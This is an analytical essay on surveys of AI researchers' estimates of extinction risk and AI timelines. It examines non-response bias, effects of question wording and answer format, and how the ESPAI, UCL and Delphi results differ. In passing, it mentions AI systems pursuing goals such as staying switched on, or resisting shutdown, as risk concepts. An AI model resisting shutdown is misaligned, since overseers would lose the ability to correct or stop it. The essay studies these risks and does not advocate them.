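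Researchers can also assign a high probability to disaster and still be hopeful overall. In the 2023 wave, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Likewise, 59% of pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely *good* outcome. Someone who quotes only the extinction figure could therefore easily mistake a worried optimist for a pessimist.

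### The people who did not reply

Nine out of ten researchers who received the 2024 invitation did not take the survey, and they may think differently from those who did. A reader called lilly, commenting on the 2023 results under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have given different answers.

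Some arithmetic shows how much depends on them. Suppose that a tenth of the researchers replied and that 51% of those gave a probability of at least 10%. The figure for all the researchers then depends on what the others would have said:

| Share of non-respondents who would have given at least 10% | Share of all invited researchers |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51% |
| 40% | about 41% |
| 20% | about 23% |
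| 0% | about 5% |

In the second row, the two groups differ only modestly, but that is enough to bring the median for all researchers below 10%, so the exact median is fragile. But the claim that hardly any AI researchers take the risk seriously would require something close to the last row, in which almost none of those who did not answer would have given a high number.

AI Impacts thinks, for several reasons, that the people who answered the survey are similar to those who didn't. The invitation is vague, so it gives unconcerned people little reason to decline. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, but by then they have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% had been the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who finished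 had skipped the later extinction question, the median answers would still have been 5%.

The team also looked up personal details of many people who did not reply in 2023. Women took part at about 66% of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who did their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the estimated risk.

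The most informative check uses a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community, the people who work professionally on preventing an AI catastrophe. It then looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole 2023 sample.

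People who had barely considered the question are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, so committed worriers can't explain the 5%. The check does less to rule out the opposite bias, in which people who dismiss the risk decline to take part. Researchers who have thought about AI extinction and find it ridiculous differ from those who have never thought about it, and may be the most likely to ignore an email about the future of AI. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only twelve people used it. Two of them said that one reason was to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from other problems. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common such refusals are, but they show that some occur.

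A low response rate isn't unusual for a survey like this. AI Impacts cites Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. It also compares its own 15% response rate in 2023 with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) achieved in a similar survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts did well by the standards of its field, but its respondents could still be unrepresentative of the researchers it invited.

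### Whether the survey dwells on extinction

Headlines in early January 2024 all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the survey's focus on extinction. If he is right, the questions may discourage researchers who reject the topic from taking part, and may make extinction more salient to those who answer.

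AI Impacts replies that the survey covers many other topics. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, including misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The other half saw extinction first, as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Most of the remaining questions are about the pace of AI progress, and the press had its own reasons for leading with extinction, the most dramatic topic.

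The low dropout rate is good evidence against the claim that people leave in protest, but weaker evidence against the worry about salience, because every respondent has read about extinction at least once before giving a probability for it. The 2016 questionnaire also included part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Reading such a passage makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. In 2023, a randomly chosen half of the respondents began with everyday dangers, so comparing the two halves' answers to the later extinction question would show whether the order made any difference.

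### Whether researchers have any basis for their numbers

Even a perfect sample of researchers might not give useful estimates of the probability of extinction, because building AI systems gives people no practice in predicting their effects on the world decades later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Armstrong and Sotala (2015), who found in a small dataset that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they write. The 2042 date in the latest ESPAI wave, 18 years after the survey, fits that pattern, but the 2016 wave's date of 2061 does not.

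The answers also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023. AI Impacts acknowledges that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate because the estimates differ so much, but adds that their combined judgement might be better than their individual ones.

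Grace gives two reasons for collecting the numbers anyway. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would reassure the public if it were true. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or speed it up assumes something about its benefits and harms. Grace would rather they rely on the guesses of many well-informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

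Her first reason holds even if the estimates are worthless as forecasts, because it treats them only as evidence of what researchers believe. The second depends on thousands of guesses being better than one, which is true only if their errors are partly independent, and ESPAI can't show whether they are. Grace says that the figures are rough estimates, and that a worrying result is a reason for more thorough study and should seldom lead anyone to act on the exact number.

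### Researchers at the frontier companies

ESPAI finds its respondents through their publications, but the companies that build the most advanced systems publish less than they used to. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies. These researchers know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. They also earn their living from AI, which might lead them to play down its dangers or overestimate its power.

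Interviews suggest that company and academic researchers differ in their views on the pace of progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about scenarios of explosive growth, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Including more company researchers in ESPAI might therefore make the dates it reports earlier. The effect on its estimates of the probability of catastrophe is harder to guess, since someone can expect very fast progress and also expect it to go well.

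In 2023, AI Impacts compared researchers in industry and academia and found that the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 5% in both groups. The comparison is of limited use because its sample includes only industry researchers who still publish.

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that safety teams were over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common that worry is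 among their colleagues.

### Samples chosen in other ways

Surveys that recruit people with an interest in AI risk produce much higher estimates. In February 2026, participants in the upcoming Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The median for the general ESPAI question was 10%, even though that question has no deadline, which should, if anything, make its answers higher.

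Self-selection can be even stronger in an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among people who answered a slightly altered version of the ESPAI question before a public event on the subject at Harvard. In another survey, which asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes, while 38% gave at least 10% on a similar question in ESPAI's 2023 wave. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical forecaster in that 2025 survey as a junior AI professional. Of those with experience in the field, 80% had five years or less.

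Other samples have given lower figures. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. ESPAI's median on a similar question was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. When estimates are this low, a few percentage points can double or halve them, so a small difference in wording or sample can look important.

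Some polls don't produce a probability. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A respondent could call something "somewhat plausible" at 2% or at 40%, so although the poll is more recent than any ESPAI wave, nobody can use it to update the ESPAI figures.

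### Familiarity and concern

The safety leaders know the arguments about AI risk better than almost anyone and gave a median two and a half times that of ESPAI's respondents. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar link within a single sample of 111 AI experts, where the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Across the whole sample, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

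Field concluded that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. This assumes that researchers who know those concepts give higher estimates of the risk because of what they know. On that view, a researcher who understands why a system might resist being switched off has learned of a danger that her colleagues have overlooked, and her higher estimate deserves more weight than theirs.

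Concern could also lead to familiarity. Priests know more theology than other people and are more likely to believe in God, but most of them believed before they began studying it. Similarly, a researcher who finds AI risk alarming reads more about it, learns the vocabulary and may end up at a summit of safety leaders, while a colleague who finds the first essay unconvincing stops reading and never comes across the term "instrumental convergence". A survey would then find that people who know the arguments about AI risk are more concerned, even if the reading had not changed anybody's mind.

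Salience could also produce a link between studying AI takeover and giving it a higher probability. People who study takeover every day can picture it easily, which might raise their estimates even if they have learned nothing new about the danger. Colleagues who have never pictured it might give estimates that are too low.

Neither survey can show whether knowledge or selection explains the gap between the median ESPAI respondent and the safety leaders, because each measured familiarity and concern at only one moment. If knowledge explains it, the median ESPAI respondent is underestimating the danger and would move towards the safety leaders' estimate after learning more. If selection explains it, the safety leaders' 25% mostly reflects who joins the safety community.

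Familiarity with AI safety concepts can't fully explain the concern in Field's survey. If 78% of his sample agreed that researchers should be concerned and 79% had never heard of instrumental convergence, then at least 57% agreed without having heard of one of AI safety's central concepts.

The link is also weak in ESPAI. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had thought about it less. The large gaps are between groups that joined their surveys in different ways, as one would expect if selection explains much of the difference. But a person can think about smarter machines for years without reading any safety literature, so ESPAI's question may not capture the kind of familiarity that Field measured.

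## How wording and answer format change stated probabilities

Two groups of researchers with the same views can give very different answers if they see different questions. AI Impacts tests for this by writing several versions of a question and assigning them to respondents at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions.

### Every task or every occupation

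The largest difference of this kind is in dates. In the 2024 wave, the 50% date for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2042. Portfolio reports a 50% date of 2098 for another group of respondents, who considered every *occupation* instead.

An occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon does, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was 56 years later, and the figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* show an even wider gap in the earlier waves:

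| Wave | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers really expect humanity to build AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations. Slow adoption could explain such a delay, but respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Some may have thought about adoption anyway, particularly when the question was about jobs.

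AI Impacts says it doesn't know what causes the gap, but notes that the questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, the occupations group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. A respondent who has just answered 2120 for one occupation can't consistently answer 2045 for all of them. The tasks group had no such prompt, and may have pictured their own kind of work. If this explanation is right, the occupations questions made the hardest cases salient, which led respondents to give later dates.

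Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a world war or an economic collapse would reasonably give a later date without that assumption. But she would have to think such a disruption very likely to add half a century to her estimate.

The way analysts process the answers may also contribute. Each respondent supplies only three points, for example a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 60 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement calls. These judgement calls matter most for distant dates. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a 50% date of 2116 is more than forty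 years beyond the latest of these dates. The two questions gave much closer results for the near future, with the tasks group reaching a 10% chance in 2027 and the occupations group in 2037.

AI Impacts also estimated the date without mentioning tasks or occupations. It asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but human-level performance in one area is easier to reach than superiority at everything.

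Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is reasonable for a reader with no reason to prefer either wording. But the two sets of answers are very different, so the result would have been different if AI Impacts had asked more people the occupations question.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varies the answer format. In the fixed-years format, it gives a number of years and asks for a probability, as in "How likely is this within 20 years?" In the fixed-probabilities format, it gives a probability and asks for a number of years, as in "In how many years will the chance reach 50%?" Someone with a settled view would give matching answers, such as "50%" to the first question and "20 years" to the second.

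The fixed-years format gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, people who estimated probabilities for fixed years gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by about 2057, 34 years away. People who estimated dates put that point at about 2040, 17 years away, so the format alone doubled the wait. AI Impacts' headline figure of 2047 combines the two groups.

In terms of probability, people who supplied dates put the chance of reaching the milestone by about 2040 at 50%. People who supplied probabilities must have put it much lower, since their estimates did not reach 50% until 17 years later.

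The cause is uncertain. Asking when the chance will reach 90% may suggest that it eventually will, leaving respondents who doubt that machines will ever do every task no natural way to say so. When people are asked for the chance within ten years instead, caution may lead them to write a small number.

Other surveys use these formats too, so it helps to check which one produced a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 question in the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The groups can be compared fairly because all three answered in the same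 format, but their dates might have been later if the institute had asked for the probability by given years. The institute's estimates of catastrophe by 2030 and 2050 use fixed years, so combining them with these dates in one argument would mix the two formats.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

In the 2022 wave, the 149 people who answered the general extinction question gave a median of 5%. Another 162 people answered the version that names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and their median was 10%.

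Loss of control over AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity. People could also use AI they fully control to design a plague. Every case that counts under the narrower question about loss of control also counts under the broader one about AI advances, so nobody can consistently give the narrower one a higher probability. If a respondent thinks loss of control has a 10% chance of causing extinction, her answer for AI advances in general must be at least 10%.

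No respondent in 2022 answered both questions, so the result doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. The groups were small, and one could have included a few more pessimists by chance. The median then exaggerates the difference because so many people answer either 5% or 10%.

In the 2023 wave, the medians were again 5% on the general question (1,321 respondents) and 10% on the loss-of-control question (661 respondents). The share who gave at least 10% was 47% on the general question and 51% on loss of control. The median reaches 10% as soon as half the group gives 10% or more, so a difference of four percentage points made one median twice the other. If the wording had no effect, the shares in two groups of this size would still differ by four points or more about one time in ten.

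Chance could therefore explain the result in each wave, but it is less convincing when the same order appears twice. A consistent population should also have produced the opposite order, with a higher share on the general question. The wording probably raised the answers about loss of control or lowered the others.

One possible explanation is the effect of detail that support theory describes. The general question leaves respondents to work out how AI could end humanity, while the narrower one names a way. Suppose a respondent's support for extinction is 5, of which 3 comes from loss of control and 2 from everything else, and her support for survival is 95. She answers the general question with 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. If the words "inability to control" make that scenario more vivid and raise its support from 3 to 8, she answers the narrower question with 8 / (8 + 95), or about 8%, even though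 it leaves out all the other causes.

This goes further than ordinary unpacking, in which the detailed description still covers the whole event. Here the question describes only one part of the event, so the added vividness has to offset the probability of the parts left out.

Some respondents may also have misread the sentence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 50% chance that this ends in extinction or disempowerment if it happens. That person should answer 20% × 50%, or 10%, but a hurried reader could take the loss of control as given and answer 50%. A few such readers would be enough to move the median past the threshold. AI Impacts could check this by asking for the two probabilities separately.

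### One number or five

When respondents in 2023 divided 100% among five long-run effects, the median for the worst effect was 5%, the same as on the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The mean was 9% for the worst effect and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment.

The 9% should, if anything, have been the higher figure, because "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The gap also cannot come from a difference between two random groups, since the people who answered the extinction question had already divided 100% among the possible outcomes earlier in the survey. Their answers could be consistent if they expected much of the danger to come from AI short of high-level machine intelligence, but it seems unlikely that enough of them believed this.

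A simpler explanation is the answer format. On the extinction question, a worried respondent can write 50% without thinking about which outcomes make up the other 50%. When she has to divide 100% among five effects, putting 50% on the worst leaves only 50% for the other four, which are described on the same page. Support theory predicts that people give an outcome a lower probability when its alternatives are spelled out like this.

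Asking respondents to divide 100% among the possible effects doesn't rule out extreme answers. Grace (2023) shows that the share of respondents who put at least 50% on the worst effect rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, while the median stayed at 5%. Still, the format makes people account for all of their probability, which is a good reason to prefer it when the mean will be used to calculate expected harm.

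### Percentages that measure something else

Some questions ask for the probability that an argument is correct, which can be mistaken for the probability of the event it describes. AI Impacts described an argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. It asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "even chance (41–60%)". When it asked directly for the chance of dramatically faster progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, the median was 20%. The questions covered different periods, but they also asked about different claims, since an argument that something *could* happen can be correct even if it never does.

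The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP, its standing panel of experts, several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched reality best. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario and changed the wording after criticism.

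Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid". Both answer 23%, but only the first is sure that most of the panel will choose something slower.

### Whether "5%" can mean "almost never"

Most people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe give whole numbers, usually round ones. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the December 2024 answers, so a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. This clustering can make a median look more precise than it is. If many people answer exactly 10%, a new sample will probably have a median of exactly 10% too, but that only shows that 10% is a popular answer.

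Whole-number percentages are especially imprecise near zero. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 must answer either 0%, which means impossible, or 1%, which is a thousand times too high. Critics of the surveys suggest that even an answer of 5% may be a polite way of saying "very unlikely".

AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the risk is minute and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and it is hard to believe that someone who writes 50% means a tiny fraction of one percent. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities far below 1%, but says this hardly affects the results.

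The arithmetic supports her, because if a quarter of respondents wrote 1% and all of them meant zero, the mean would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. The 2024 median would stay at 10% even if everyone who gave a lower figure had meant zero, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

This defence assumes that the higher answers mean what they say. If people have only a vague sense that extinction is "possible but unlikely", they have to turn that feeling into a number, and the form may suggest which numbers are normal. Imagine a questionnaire that offers these options:

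- 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%

The middle option is 1%, and a respondent without a firm view may well settle near it. If the options instead ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the middle would be 50% and the lowest answer above zero would be 10%. The order could also matter, since people reading from the top may stop at the first option that seems acceptable. ESPAI's extinction questions let respondents enter their own figure instead of choosing from a list, but asking for a percentage may itself bring to mind the numbers from 1 to 99.

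### Answers in the form "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of format when it surveyed college graduates from the general public alongside the XPT. Some gave their estimates of existential risk from AI as percentages. Others first saw the odds of unrelated rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

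People who have just read about lightning may feel that the end of humanity must be rarer still, and choose X to match. Or the form "1 in X" may be enough to suggest a small chance, because most people know it from lotteries. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it changed the examples and the answer format together:

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
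|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Higher estimates | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | Estimates almost a million times lower |

In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader expected the odds format to lower estimates even with few examples, while another thought the examples of rare events caused most of the reduction. The second reader proposed giving some people percentages with examples of rare events, and others odds with everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance that a die lands on five. Testing these two missing combinations would settle whether the format or the examples had the larger effect.

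The institute did not report a test of the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it would be weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a weaker effect could still be very large. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000, an estimate of 5% would become 1 in 200,000.

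Grace cautions against relying too heavily on the result, because she knows of only one study that has found it and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. She adds that if thinking about other rare events led people to much lower estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower figures than their colleagues, and they don't. This last point is weaker, because people who find the risk tiny may stop thinking about it.

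The experiment suggests that many members of the public have no stable probability in mind. A person who would say 5% on one form and 1 in 20 million on another is expressing a feeling about the risk, so neither figure should be used in an expected-harm calculation. No one has run the test on AI researchers, so we don't know how many of them also lack a stable estimate.

### What survives a change of wording

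In 2023, AI Impacts measured the risk of an extremely bad outcome in four ways, all of them in percentages:

| Question | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of five long-run effects | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 10% | 51% |

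In every version of the AI Impacts question, a substantial minority of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was never below 5% in any wave. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI researchers as a group consider the risk negligible. Whether researchers appear to put the risk at 5% or 10% depends on which version of the question is cited, as does any ranking of loss of control against other causes.

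Opinions about what society should do may be less sensitive to wording than probabilities are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, on bias in AI systems. The example made no difference, and 70% of all respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But adding an example changes a question much less than asking about occupations instead of tasks does.

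Trends can also be reliable when levels are not, provided that the wording stays the same from wave to wave. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier for every task and 48 years earlier for every occupation. Even with the more cautious format, the 50% date for every task was 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. The trend between 2016 and 2022 was less clear, because the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. The question about tasks alone would have suggested that researchers had barely changed their minds, and the question about occupations alone that they had become much more sceptical.

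## Why lists of top concerns differ from estimates of harm

In the summer of 2024, between the last two waves of ESPAI, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question didn't ask for a probability, and only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. In those two ESPAI waves, the median researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% or 10% chance. AI researchers seem to take extinction seriously in the ESPAI results but hardly think about it in the UCL ones.

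### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sampled people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. They found 165,226 authors, emailed a random selection of 99,516 and offered no payment. Their sample is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

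The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 of their responses (4.3%). Of these 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry.

To turn those answers into numbers, the team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team revised to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

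| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, but its rank depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. The ESPAI question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and many people who worry about controlling AI have one or the other in mind. If the last three rows of the table were a single category, it would hold up to 8.4% of the answers and come fourth, just behind misinformation. That grouping is probably too broad, since some worries about alignment concern ordinary bad decisions. Other categories could also be combined. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about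 extinction or loss of control are a small minority however one groups the answers, but 3% is the lowest of several defensible figures.

The largest categories are also the vaguest. Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse gave a specific example. A researcher who wrote "misuse" may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic or a plagiarised essay, so the answer is weak evidence of how much harm that researcher expects.

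### How both results can be true

The UCL question records only the concern each person puts first. If every researcher put extinction second, the share who named it would be zero.

Suppose a researcher is almost certain that AI-generated misinformation will damage elections this decade, and gives extinction a 10% chance this century. If she is asked in a survey what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation", because it is likely and close, and she has already seen it happen. She can then put the probability of extinction at 10% in ESPAI without having changed her mind.

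Suppose a researcher gives AI a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people but names misinformation as her main concern. Her 10% implies 800 million expected deaths, which is surely more than she expects from misinformation. So either she doesn't rank her concerns by expected harm or she doesn't quite believe her 10%. Sceptics of the ESPAI figures will prefer the second explanation, and it is plausible, given that the public's answers changed with the question format. But people often leave their largest risks off their list of worries. A healthy fifty-year-old may put her chance of eventually dying of heart disease well above 10% and still say she worries most about her job.

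No one can tell from these surveys which explanation is right, because their samples differed and neither survey included both questions. AI Impacts came closest in 2023, when it asked for ratings of concern as well as probabilities, but its respondents rated each scenario separately and did not have to name their greatest worry.

Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", but the result doesn't support so strong an answer. It shows that existential risk is the top concern of few researchers, but doesn't show how many worry about it at all.

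O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as surveys like ESPAI do, treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The variety of answers they collected supports the last point, since asking for a probability of extinction could not have revealed that 5% of researchers worry most about hype. But a single written worry hides at least as much uncertainty as a percentage, because it doesn't show how likely or how bad the respondent thinks the outcome is.

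They also conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" and don't expect it to become superintelligent. This is doubtful, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, although the survey left the term undefined. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). People's worries therefore depend partly on what they expect from the technology, but even among those who think AGI is inevitable, about 95% named something other than existential risk or alignment.

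### Open questions, lists and rating scales

The UCL survey also shows how much the question format affects the answers. Besides the open question, O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms and asked which AI could cause. The three most common choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open answers, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% training data, while 1.2% mentioned security and 0.9% fraud.

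Memory explains only part of this difference. Researchers could tick several items on the list, and ticking a harm meant only that they thought AI could cause it. Some worries about cybercrime probably fell under "malicious use". But a list also reminds people of harms they wouldn't have thought of unprompted.

Respondents given a list can neglect risks that aren't on it, just as mechanics in the fault-tree experiment neglected causes missing from the diagram. Whoever writes the list decides what respondents will consider. An open question avoids this, but whoever sorts the answers afterwards has much the same power.

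A rating scale adds information about strength, since a respondent can rate one risk 5 and another 2. But she can also rate everything 5, which doesn't much help an organisation decide what to work on first. Asking for the top three forces a choice but doesn't show how far apart third and fourth place are. Each format loses different information, so it is useful to collect several from the same people, as the MIT-led Delphi study does.

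### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts by emailing people in their database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, contacting professional networks and publishing a form where people could volunteer. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

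The experts considered 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add written reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the whole panel's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Two of them give an idea of the levels:

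| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale does not cover a loss of $50 billion. People who tested it said that some present-day damage already exceeded the original $10 billion threshold for catastrophic harm, so the team raised the threshold to $100 billion and left a gap below it.

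Even the higher threshold is easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well overall. Others wrote that scams or cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world more than $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over the five years. The study therefore counts accumulated losses from ordinary crime and unemployment as a "catastrophe". This is one reason its probabilities are far higher than those of forecasting panels, which ask about the death of a tenth of humanity.

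The experts gave each set of probabilities twice, once assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks (*business as usual*) and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks (*pragmatic mitigations*). The team deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

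In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the same five years, without ranking them. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, followed by the two others that made the top five by concern.

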